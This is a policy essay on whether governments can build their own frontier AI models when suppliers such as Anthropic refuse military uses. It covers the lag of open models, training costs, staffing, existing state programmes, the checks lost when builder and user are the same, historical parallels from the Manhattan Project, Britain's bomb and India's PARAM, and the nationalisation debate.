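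The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. An average over several months is therefore more useful than a figure from release day. Epoch AI calculated the lag for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and got an average of four months, counting an open model as caught up if the closed model was not significantly better. The average rose to six months when Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

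Cyber skills, which matter more to armed forces than most things benchmarks measure, take longer to reach open models. In July AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months for Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch AI's cyber index. The House committees say the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds. They cite an American developer's report that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier.

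The true gap is probably somewhat larger than the general figures suggest. Developers of open models seem to tune them more aggressively to public tests, and closed developers keep some of their best models unreleased. A LessWrong analysis, *how far behind are open models*, compared public with private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of the difference may come from testers running the open models through outside providers that degrade them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated in the spring that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. None of these measurements supports Grogan's claim in March that open models had already reached frontier performance.

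If no other supplier will help, a restriction on a closed model delays a determined state by roughly three to eight months. For example, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March, a month after the release of Claude Opus 4.6. By June anyone could download GLM-5.2. In AISI's tests, it performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, but only matched Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on longer simulated attacks. Switching to the open model would take more time, as with any new supplier.

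That delay applies to abilities that only the newest models have. A state that wants to link location records to names and addresses may find that an existing open model is good enough, and then one company's refusal doesn't delay it at all. A state that wants to keep up with the best AI can copy the closed models' abilities within months, but those models will have improved by then, so it stays several months behind for as long as their developers keep refusing. That lag could matter a great deal in a contest between two advanced militaries, but it matters very little for surveillance of a population that can't fight back.

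The lag also depends on which country wants the model. The Pentagon has strong security reasons to avoid Chinese models, so Ergo's six months describes its position better than Kimi's three. The lag could lengthen for other countries too. The House committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, which presumably would not affect the PLA's access. If Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distillation, as those committees believe, American companies could widen the gap by catching more fraudulent accounts.

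## What a government needs to build its own model

A state that relies on open-weight models stays months behind the best closed ones. To do better without accepting a supplier's terms, it has to train its own model, which takes computing power, researchers, data, methods and time. A rich country can easily afford the computing power for one training run. Good researchers and unpublished methods are much harder to get, and no government has yet publicly shown that it can build a model close to the best current ones.

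### The price of a training run

Developers measure training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published some of the company's training figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). On LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Anthropic as adding that many took "considerably less" and notes that the totals include the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest models could still have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models, and guessed that one of them used 3 × 10²⁶.

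Nvidia's H100 chip can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In a large training run it manages about 4 × 10¹⁴, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other. A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ a second × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

With 20,000 chips, that takes about 145 days. At $2 an hour it costs about $140 million, but rents in autumn 2026 were higher.

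| Chip and price | Dollars per chip-hour | Cost of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| H100, round figure | 2.00 | $140 million |
| H100, actual rentals in mid-October | 2.74 | $190 million |
| H100, late November | 2.95 | $205 million |
| H100, advertised in mid-October | 3.53 | $245 million |
| B200, late November | 9.52 | $295 million |

The October prices come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and the November prices from its *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The last row assumes the newer B200 does 9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, 20,000 B200s would finish in 64 days, so the customer would pay more but save almost three months.

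These prices could easily change before a government signed a contract. The price of the H200, which calculates no faster than the H100 but has more memory, rose almost 15 percent in one week of November. At about the same time, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of chips.

A military usually can't train a model on secret data in an ordinary cloud company's data centers, which is why the Pentagon is asking Congress for its own. Each chip costs roughly $40,000, including its share of the servers and cables, so 20,000 chips would cost about $800 million. They would need around 30 megawatts of power. The government would keep the machines and could use them to train its next model. China would have trouble buying that many good chips, but most American allies wouldn't.

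The calculation also assumes an experienced team. The best public check is Apertus, a model that Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained on chips of the H100's generation. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that training took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations and about 6 million chip-hours, which works out at 3.1 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip. The chip-hours exclude failures and downtime. With those included, they think a team with a working setup could realistically repeat the run in 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. At that efficiency, 10²⁶ operations would take about 131 million chip-hours, which is nine months on 20,000 chips and about $390 million at the late November price.

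Even the higher figure is small for a large military. The Pentagon spends close to $1 trillion a year, so the run would cost less than four hours' spending.

### What the final run leaves out

The final training run is the last step of a long research programme. Researchers first train many smaller models to find out which data and designs work, and some of the large runs fail. DeepSeek calculated its $5.6 million figure for training its V3 model by multiplying 2.8 million chip-hours by $2, and noted in its report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and that only a minority of that went to the final runs of the models it released.

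If the final training run takes a fifth of the computing budget, a programme with a $205 million final run spends about $1 billion on computing. In 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that researchers' pay, including company shares, made up 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing several leading models.

The government then has to run the model for its users, and GenAI.mil alone has well over a million of them. It also has to start on the next version almost at once. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for its models' error in predicting text, which has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Improvement on tests of what the models can do hasn't sped up nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why. But if a state spends two years matching today's best model, the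 leaders will probably be a long way ahead again.

The United States can afford to spend a billion dollars a year on a model, and so can several other countries that want one badly enough. That is a lot for a small defense ministry, especially if the result is slightly worse than a model it could download for free.

### Researchers and their pay

Under normal pay rules, governments can't offer a whole team the pay that AI companies do. The ordinary US civil service pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, while the Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's average employee received about $1.5 million a year in shares. In an extreme case, Meta reportedly offered one researcher about $250 million over four years.

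The civil service pay scale is a bigger obstacle than the total cost. A hundred researchers at $1.5 million each would cost $150 million a year, less than the final training run, but the pay scale makes it hard to hire them directly. A government can get around this by using contractors. Contractors run most of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, for example, so the scientists there aren't on the civil service scale. The government would still have to justify to voters paying researchers several times the president's salary.

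Some people accept far less money because they care about the work. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has hired senior staff from Google DeepMind and OpenAI on public salaries. But the institute tests other people's models, and someone who joins it to make AI safer might not want to build a model for military targeting.

Security clearance requirements further limit whom a government can hire. Many of the best AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, and the Pentagon can rarely clear them for secret work. Researchers it can clear may wait months for approval and then be unable to publish what they discover.

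The main American recruitment schemes of 2026 don't look like attempts to hire a team to build a frontier model. In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management announced US Tech Force, which aimed to bring about 1,000 technologists into federal agencies for two years at roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Big technology companies agreed to consider them for jobs afterwards. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced "War Force", also for young recruits on two-year terms, and promised "policymaking and national-scale impact" (Tucker 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*). The Army also opened a new career field for officers who specialise in AI.

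These schemes should help the Pentagon test models and connect them to its own software, which it badly needs. But two years is barely enough time to train one large model, and someone in a first job won't have done it before. This fits the advice in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023), a thesis based on surveys and interviews with leaders of AI firms. Bowne thinks the Pentagon should train its own talent but can't adopt AI quickly enough without commercial companies, and he wants it to become a better customer.

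Unlike the United States, Israel can call up reservists, many of whom work for technology companies, and order them to build a model.

### Data and training methods

A government can easily get the text for pretraining, the first stage of training. The Swiss team collected 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in more than 1,800 languages from openly available sources, even though it excluded every website whose owner had opted out of AI crawling. A military could do the same, and it may also have secret records that no company can get.

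Later training is harder to copy. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. The developer has to build those tasks and a reliable way to grade the answers. Companies learn a lot about this from millions of customers, and they rarely publish the details.

Kaplan's data show that these later stages matter a lot, so a government could pay for an excellent pretraining run and still end up with a mediocre model. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's combined index of ability tests. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149. The tests used different settings for different models, so small gaps mean little, but the gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is probably too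 big to dismiss.

Better methods also make training cheaper. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability, and estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level fell about sixfold a year. If that continues, matching a model that costs $205 million to train today will cost about $34 million in a year and $6 million in two. The estimate is very rough, with a plausible range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. It depends on how much extra computing power improves a model, which Ho and colleagues could measure in only three families of Meta's Llama models.

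A newcomer may not get the full saving. It doesn't know the leading companies' unpublished methods, although Chinese developers describe many of theirs in detail. Some methods also work well only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one design saves 10 percent in a small run but makes a large run four times as efficient. A team that can afford only small experiments might try that design and wrongly reject it.

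Training Apertus took about one fifteenth of 10²⁶ operations. By the formula that Ho and colleagues use, fifteen times as much computing power adds about 0.45 points on their scale, and the best models have been improving by 0.55 points a year. By this rough estimate, the shortage of computing power explains a lag of about ten months. Apertus was further behind than that when it came out in September 2025. It had no training in step-by-step reasoning of the kind that produced o3, which more chips alone would not have provided, and the team listed reinforcement learning on maths and code as future work.

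### How long it takes

A state that starts with nothing should probably allow about two years to build its own model. The Swiss AI Initiative began in December 2023 and released Apertus 21 months later, with a core team of 17 people and about 70 other contributors. Much of the delay came from a faulty chip driver, operating system crashes and slow storage, which are ordinary engineering problems that spending more on chips would not have fixed any sooner.

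Private newcomers with far bigger budgets haven't been much faster. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the company released Grok 3, its first model to compete with the leaders, in February 2025. It had experienced researchers from the start and could buy 100,000 chips without a legislature's approval. A defense ministry would have to get a budget approved, buy equipment under public purchasing rules and get security clearances for its staff, so it may take longer than two years.

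Adapting an open-weight model takes weeks or months, which explains why most governments choose it.

### What governments have built so far

| Programme | How it got its model | How near the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 8200, Israel | Trained it on intercepted Arabic; starting point undisclosed | A specialist tool, probably far behind in general ability |
| Apertus, Switzerland | Trained it from scratch | A year or more behind at release |
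| Defense AI agency, France | Adapts existing models and uses Mistral's | As near as Mistral's models |
| NIPRGPT, United States | Ran existing open models | As near as those models |
| Genesis Mission, United States | Plans to train scientific models; also works with AI companies | Has plans for enough chips, but no general frontier model of its own |

In March 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was training a language model on huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls and messages. The unit wanted a chatbot that could answer questions about the people it was watching. Commercial models were poor at spoken Arabic dialects because few private conversations appear on the internet. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, a former military intelligence technologist, had told a conference in Tel Aviv that the team tried to collect all the Arabic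 data the state had ever had.

The unit lacked people who knew how to train such a model, so after the attacks of October 7, 2023, it relied on reservists from technology companies. Ori Goshen, who helps run the Israeli developer AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of his employees had worked on the project during their reserve duty. He said a spy agency needs AI that runs on a closed network because it can't send its secrets to ChatGPT.

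The reports don't establish whether the unit trained the model from scratch or started with an open one. Starting with an open model would have been much easier, because a model trained only on phone calls would learn very little about anything else. In April 2025 The New York Times described an Israeli military chatbot for Arabic, probably the same one, that sometimes returned pictures of pipes when officers asked about guns. A chatbot that makes such mistakes is far behind the best models, but the unit may not care, because a model that understands Gazan slang fairly well is more useful to it than one that excels at mathematics.

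Apertus, a civilian Swiss project, shows that public institutions can train a large model from scratch with their own staff and computers. Its general language scores were similar to those of Llama 3.1, which Meta had released 14 months earlier. That is a respectable result for a small country, though Llama 3.1 wasn't the best model even in 2024. The Swiss also worked under constraints that a military wouldn't accept, such as respecting every website's opt-out and devoting 40 percent of the training text to languages other than English.

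Another government had come closer to the best models in 2023. The Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, trained Falcon 180B from scratch. Hugging Face judged that it typically performed between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which was then the best model in the world. The institute owned the finished model but depended on an American company, Amazon, which rented it about 7 million chip-hours to train it. The institute's later models have been smaller, and none has come as close to the best.

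France set up a defense AI agency in 2024 with about €300 million a year and put a former Google DeepMind employee, Bertrand Rondepierre, in charge. The agency has its own classified supercomputer, but it mostly adapts existing models and builds them into military systems. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement that lets the services use models and software from Mistral, a French company, on French-controlled computers. Buying is an understandable choice, because at the late November price a single training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost more than half of the agency's annual budget. France has avoided dependence on an American supplier, but a French supplier could also limit how the military uses its models.

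In June 2024 the US Air Force Research Laboratory launched NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot that let military staff use existing open models on government computers for unclassified work. Its name led some people to think that the Air Force had built a rival to GPT. The Army blocked it from Army networks in April 2025 over data security concerns, and the Air Force shut it down at the end of that year, just after GenAI.mil opened. The Pentagon learned from the experiment how many of its people wanted such a tool, but not how to train a frontier model.

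The Genesis Mission is much more ambitious. To launch it, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy in November 2025 to combine its supercomputers and scientific data, and to train models for problems in fields such as energy, materials and biology. The department also designs nuclear weapons, so it has plenty of scientists who can do secret work. It has announced a machine called Solstice with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200. On the assumptions used above, Solstice could do 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks.

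So the United States is the state most likely to build a frontier model if it decides to. For now, the mission's goal is to build specialised scientific models, and it relies heavily on industry. Nvidia and Oracle are partners in Solstice, and in December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### The Pentagon did not say it was building its own model

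Cameron Stanley told Bloomberg in an interview that the Pentagon was putting several language models into "government-owned environments" and that engineering work on them had begun. Many news stories based on the interview in March 2026 gave the impression that the Pentagon had started to build a replacement for Claude.

An environment here means the computers and network on which a model runs. A government can own those without having trained the model, as the Pentagon did when it ran its delivered copy of Claude. The engineering work could be only the connections and security checks that any new model needs. Bloomberg Government described efforts to "install a different large-language model", which suggests that the model already existed and that the previous paragraph's phrase "to develop alternatives" didn't mean training a new one.

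Some reporters understood this at the time. heise's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* said the new models probably included OpenAI's, although Stanley hadn't named the company. The English version, translated from German, quotes Stanley as saying that "development work" on the models had begun, so a reader who saw only that sentence could still have misunderstood.

The replacements for Claude that officials later named all came from companies, which settles the question. The Pentagon might also have a secret project, but Stanley's statement is not evidence of one.

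The mistake makes it seem that a government could build its own model in a few weeks after a dispute with a supplier. The Pentagon needed six months just to replace one company's model with others that already worked.

### If AI does the research

AI could reduce the need for scarce researchers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said on December 4 that AI is starting to take over more of the research into training methods, so progress may speed up even if training runs don't get much bigger. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he also wants regulation to start at 10²⁵ operations, because a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss some capable models. At the late November price, 10²⁵ operations cost about $20 million. Another LessWrong user, replying to backslashN, concluded that secret projects will be easier than people had thought.

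AI agents would first help a state programme with engineering. They can write training code, look for the cause of a crash and run experiments overnight. The Swiss team spent months on such problems, and a similar team today could probably finish faster with fewer people. A government would still need a few experts who can tell when an agent's plan is bad, because a wrong decision about a large run can waste months of computing. It would also still need chips and electricity, and it may well want more chips than before because agents make experiments easier to start.

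AI research agents will probably help the leading companies more than they help governments. The companies have the best agents, sometimes months before anyone else, and far more chips for testing the agents' ideas. The agents would help a government reach today's frontier sooner and with a smaller staff, but the frontier would also move faster.

A government would also have trouble getting access to a leading company's model to help build its own. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models to develop competing ones, and a secret project can't send its code to a company's computers. The project would need a copy to run on its own computers, from a supplier willing to help build its own replacement. Otherwise it would have to use an open-weight model. These are already good enough for much of the routine engineering, but not for finding the methods that the leading companies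 keep secret.

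## What changes when the government is its own supplier

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it was a separate organisation with its own owners, lawyers and reputation. If a government trains a good enough model itself, the builders and the users answer to the same leaders, and nobody outside the government has to agree to how it is used.

### The limits that disappear

When a department owns its model, the only usage policy is the one it writes for itself. The department can delete a rule as soon as it becomes inconvenient, and no other party can complain of a breach. The government also decides what, if anything, the model refuses.

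Nobody outside the government can withhold the next version either. If the director of a state laboratory refused to train a model for autonomous weapons, a minister could replace the director with someone more willing.

Most public statements and lawsuits would also disappear. Amodei published his refusal the day before Hegseth's deadline. An official with the same objection would normally have to raise it in private, and might commit a crime by describing a secret programme to a reporter. A government laboratory probably couldn't sue, because one part of the US executive branch can rarely sue another. Without Anthropic's lawsuits, Michael's memo might not have become public, and no judge would have tested its claims.

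The US national laboratories are an intermediate case. Contractors run most of them and can leave, but the government owns the buildings and the computers. When it changed the managing contractor at Los Alamos in 2006 and again in 2018, the laboratory kept designing nuclear weapons.

### The checks that remain

The armed forces would still have their own rules and lawyers. Inspectors, courts and legislators could still intervene. These checks already exist when the military uses a company's model, so switching to a state-built model removes the company's check without adding a new one.

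Inspectors depend on the people they inspect for access and sometimes for their jobs. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. Courts only hear a challenge from someone who can show harm, which is difficult when the harm is secret. In 2013 the US Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it couldn't prove that the government was likely to intercept their messages.

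Legislators' control of the money helps only if they know what it buys. Britain's atomic bomb programme is an example. According to a chronology from the British Academy, officials briefed Winston Churchill in December 1951 on how Clement Attlee's governments had concealed the bomb's cost from Parliament. The following October, the MP Emrys Hughes asked about more than £100 million of atomic spending that Parliament hadn't known about. Churchill, by then prime minister again, replied that he was content to follow the previous government's precedent, as Hansard (1952), the record of Parliament's debates, shows. Another MP objected that the year's published estimates contained exactly £100 million, which anyone could have looked up. But four years later a minister still refused to tell Hughes how much of the money had gone on nuclear weapons (Hansard (1956)).

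Parliament wasn't entirely passive. *Dissenting Visions* (Roitto, 2015) challenges the historian Margaret Gowing's view that it had no say in the early years. Still, MPs can't easily judge whether a weapon is worth the money if ministers won't tell them what it costs.

A state can restore some of the separation between builder and user. Since 1947 a civilian agency, now the Department of Energy, has been responsible for designing American nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon has been the customer. A similar arrangement for AI, with a third body testing the models, would at least mean that somebody other than the user knew what a model could do, though the builder, tester and user would all still work for the same president.

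### Scientists as a check

The people who build a state's model can decline to join, argue from within, resign, or disclose what they know. Scientists did all four during the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs.

Lise Meitner, who had helped explain nuclear fission, turned down an invitation to join the British team in 1943. Many other physicists accepted, and her absence had no visible effect on the work.

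Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, joined because he feared Germany would get the bomb first. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of that year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its own bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave.

The project's intelligence chief then produced a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat easily disproved it, because the agents had invented conversations on dates he could check. The chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve, and a box of all his research notes and letters vanished on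 the way.

In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Joseph Rotblat the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. The first bomb test took place less than seven months later, and there is no sign that his departure slowed the work. It had more effect on his later career. He moved into medical physics, helped found the Pugwash Conferences on nuclear weapons, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them.

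Others argued from within the project. On June 1, 1945, the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory heard about this and formed a group under the physicist James Franck. Ten days later they warned that other countries might have nuclear bombs within ten years, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). They wanted international control of atomic power and proposed demonstrating the bomb to the world in an uninhabited place before using it on a city. In the Franck Report (1945), they admitted that they did "not presume to speak authoritatively" on national policy.

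Franck took the report to Washington on June 12. The committee met on June 21 and reaffirmed its decision, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*. The public first saw the report in early 1946, after officials had censored some passages. In July 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard collected about 70 signatures on a petition to Truman, but it didn't reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima.

The scientists had more success once they could speak in public. In 1945 and 1946 they lobbied against a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic energy. Congress instead passed the McMahon Act, which put a civilian commission in charge and also cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets.

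The disclosure with the greatest effect was espionage by Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, who gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union and probably saved Soviet scientists a year or more. A later leak did more for democratic control. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, revealed that it was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress ended that programme two years later. Snowden faces criminal charges in the United States and has lived in Russia ever since. Few engineers would accept those consequences, and a government can't rely on leaks as a safeguard, because leakers may also expose secrets that deserve protection.

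### Secrecy and replaceable staff

Secrecy weakens all these responses. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers didn't know what they were making, so they had no reason to object. Those who did know couldn't easily find out whether others shared their doubts. Rotblat thought some colleagues had stayed because they feared for their careers. Objecting together can solve that problem, since a manager can't ruin everyone's career, but he wasn't allowed to discuss his reasons for leaving with them. The Google and OpenAI employees who campaigned in 2026 could at least see how many people had signed.

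Rotblat's other explanations don't depend on secrecy. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some scientists hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. He believed the majority were content to let others decide how to use their work.

Resignations matter more when a government can't replace the people who leave. AI researchers have more leverage than Rotblat did, because few people know how to train a leading model. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* stresses how much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can't simply hand it over to others. If thirty such people left a state programme together, they might delay the next model by months.

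However, researchers would have to leave early, because a walkout after training mainly affects later versions of the model. Their leverage will also shrink as AI agents take over more of the work. A government can also plan for dissent by recruiting people who already accept military uses, or by ordering researchers to serve, as Israel did with reservists.

### Britain's atomic bomb

Some people argue that if suppliers refuse, governments will build their own technology and face no outside limits. Britain after 1945 looks like a strong example. British scientists had helped develop the American bomb, and Churchill and Roosevelt had agreed that cooperation would continue after the war, but the McMahon Act ended it in August 1946. In January 1947, Attlee and five other ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb.

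But Britain had wanted its own bomb before the Act. In August 1945 Attlee told colleagues that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was an atomic bomb on another great city. His ministers approved a reactor to make plutonium that December, eight months before the Act. *What's the Context?* (2022), by the British government's historians, says the 1947 decision "formalised what many had assumed" since Hiroshima.

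In 1949 the Americans offered to make some of their bombs available for British use if Britain ended its programme. Britain refused, replying that depending on others for such a weapon was not "compatible with our status as a first class power". It might have accepted if it had needed only protection.

Still, the refusal made an American bomb unavailable when Britain was choosing, and forced British engineers to work out much of the production process again. According to an opinion article in the UK Defence Journal, one of them, Sir Leonard Owen, later called the Act "probably one of the best things that happened" because it made them think for themselves.

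Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, almost six years after the formal decision to build it and seven years after the Americans. Nobody knows how much sooner it would have finished with American help. Construction alone cost £44 million by March 1953, and the whole programme took about 11 percent of the Ministry of Supply's budget from 1946 to 1952. The two economic ministers had argued in October 1946 that the country couldn't afford a £30–40 million uranium plant, and Attlee left them out of the group that made the final decision.

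Britain's atomic bomb worked, but it closely followed a 1945 American design, and four weeks later the United States tested a far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Britain needed another five years to match that. It had only ten atomic bombs in 1955.

In 1958 Congress reopened nuclear cooperation with Britain, partly because Britain now had something to offer. At the first exchange the Americans disclosed nine weapon designs and the British seven, some of which impressed the Americans. But by the end of 1962 Britain was arranging to buy American Polaris missiles, and its defence minister told colleagues that it couldn't afford to develop an alternative from scratch. Building its own bomb had earned Britain better treatment from the United States, but it still bought American weapons.

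### India's PARAM supercomputer

In the 1980s India wanted American supercomputers to forecast the monsoon, but the US government worried that Indian scientists would use them to design nuclear weapons. After a year of deadlock, the two governments reached a tentative deal on safeguards in December 1986 (The Christian Science Monitor, *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*). India set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in August 1988 to build its own supercomputer. C-DAC says it delivered the machine, the PARAM 8000, in July 1991 after 300 person-years of work (C-DAC, *Supercomputing in India*).

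The United States sold India a Cray, then the leading make of supercomputer, for weather forecasting, under strict conditions and with American security at the site until 1994, according to India Environment Portal's *Fray over Cray*. India never received another Cray, intended for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. The company built that machine around 1990, but India gave up on the deal in December 1992 after a two-year dispute over safeguards, according to *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach 1993). C-DAC had already been working on India's own supercomputer, PARAM, for more than two years when the dispute began, so the lost Bangalore sale can't have caused the programme, despite the popular account that India built PARAM because America refused it a Cray.

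The earlier American delays probably hastened India's work on its own supercomputer. UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, names two motives for that work: the trouble over the weather computer and a "firm belief" that India could develop its own technology. At least one other Indian laboratory had planned a parallel supercomputer, but its former director said the laboratory couldn't get the money earlier. American obstruction may have helped C-DAC get the budget that other projects lacked.

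That budget was modest. Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) put the cost at 370 million rupees, when a single advanced Cray cost as much as 300 million. The 370 million rupees were worth roughly $27 million at the 1988 exchange rate but only about $12 million by 1993, which may be why American accounts make PARAM look even cheaper. By October 1993, C-DAC had sold 20 machines in India and four abroad.

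The PARAM's performance is easy to exaggerate. Auerbach reported that the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, though far behind the best Crays. The 28-fold figure probably compares theoretical speeds. The original PARAM 8000, with 256 processors, could in theory do a billion calculations a second but managed 100 to 200 million in practice, according to a copy of a Wikipedia article on iiab.live. An old single-processor Cray had a theoretical maximum of a little over 200 million. The first PARAM was therefore probably in the same class as the Cray, still a real achievement for a three-year programme.

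Americans disagreed about whether the policy had worked. A Cray executive complained to Auerbach that Washington had "essentially created competition" for American companies. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons, thought it had worked, because India had to spend years building something less powerful than the best Crays. Both were partly right, but India could use PARAM in its nuclear programme without anyone's permission, whereas guards at the weather centre had reportedly turned away Indian missile engineers who wanted to use the Cray there.

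### When refusal leads to independence

In both Britain and India, a supplier's refusal strengthened people who already wanted a national programme. These two cases are a biased sample because both programmes succeeded. South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, gave up secret nuclear weapons programmes under American pressure because they depended on the United States for their defence.

The argument is weaker still for a developer that bans only two uses. The McMahon Act cut Britain off from every available source of help, while the Pentagon could turn to other AI companies. A customer with good alternatives has little reason to spend years building its own model. If every leading developer refused, or if an ally lost all access to American models, the British case would be a much better guide.

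### The debate on nationalisation

A government could also become its own supplier by taking over companies that already have good models. This overlaps with proposals for a single state project. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) reports that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and that in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". By June 2026 Palantir's Alex Karp was warning other technology executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the leading developers (Fortune, 2026).

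The main argument for public ownership is democratic control. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and says that oligarchs shouldn't hold it. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, makes a more detailed proposal. If the two companies fail financially, the government would turn them into national laboratories under closer supervision by Congress and run their data centers like public utilities. Schneier and Sanders argue that public models could be open and transparent, and that ending the race between companies would save a lot of computing power. Public ownership would also end the private veto that troubles Michael and Rozenshtein.

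Most of the benefits Schneier and Sanders describe come from openness, though, and a military project would be secret. Civilian management wouldn't guarantee openness either. Britain's bomb programme was secret even though it was formally a civil project staffed by civil servants. Their proposal would serve the public best if the new laboratories published their work and Congress, rather than the Pentagon, set the terms for its military use.

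Opponents worry most about concentrated power. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, and thinks it is dangerous to give any individual so much responsibility. Nationalisation wouldn't solve that problem, because it would move decisions about AI from several executives to the president. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned that leaders could seize power by exploiting the weakness in the chain of command that O'Keefe describes. Rival private developers at least make it harder for one leader to control all the best models.

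Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, opposes government control more generally. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he describes the demand for it as recurring with every major technology. A narrower objection is that governments are slow. In 2024, a policy group at Vanderbilt University proposed that the US government build its own AI, from chips to applications. Lockwood (2024) responded in *A critique of the call for public AI* that six months is nothing to a government but "an eternity in the AI industry".

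A takeover could also drive away the people who make a company valuable. Schneier and Sanders would set researchers' pay at civil service levels and let anyone unhappy with that leave. Many probably would, given the pay gap. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that China has the same problem, since a nationalised laboratory that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with plenty of state computing power. Beijing therefore has good reason to steer its private developers instead of seizing them.

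People also disagree about whether a state project would be safer. Without competitors, it could spend more time on testing and guard its weights better than a company does. But Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American Manhattan Project for AI would alarm China and invite sabotage, in which case the project would still be in a race. Hegseth's January memorandum stresses speed, which gives little reason to expect a Pentagon laboratory to be cautious.

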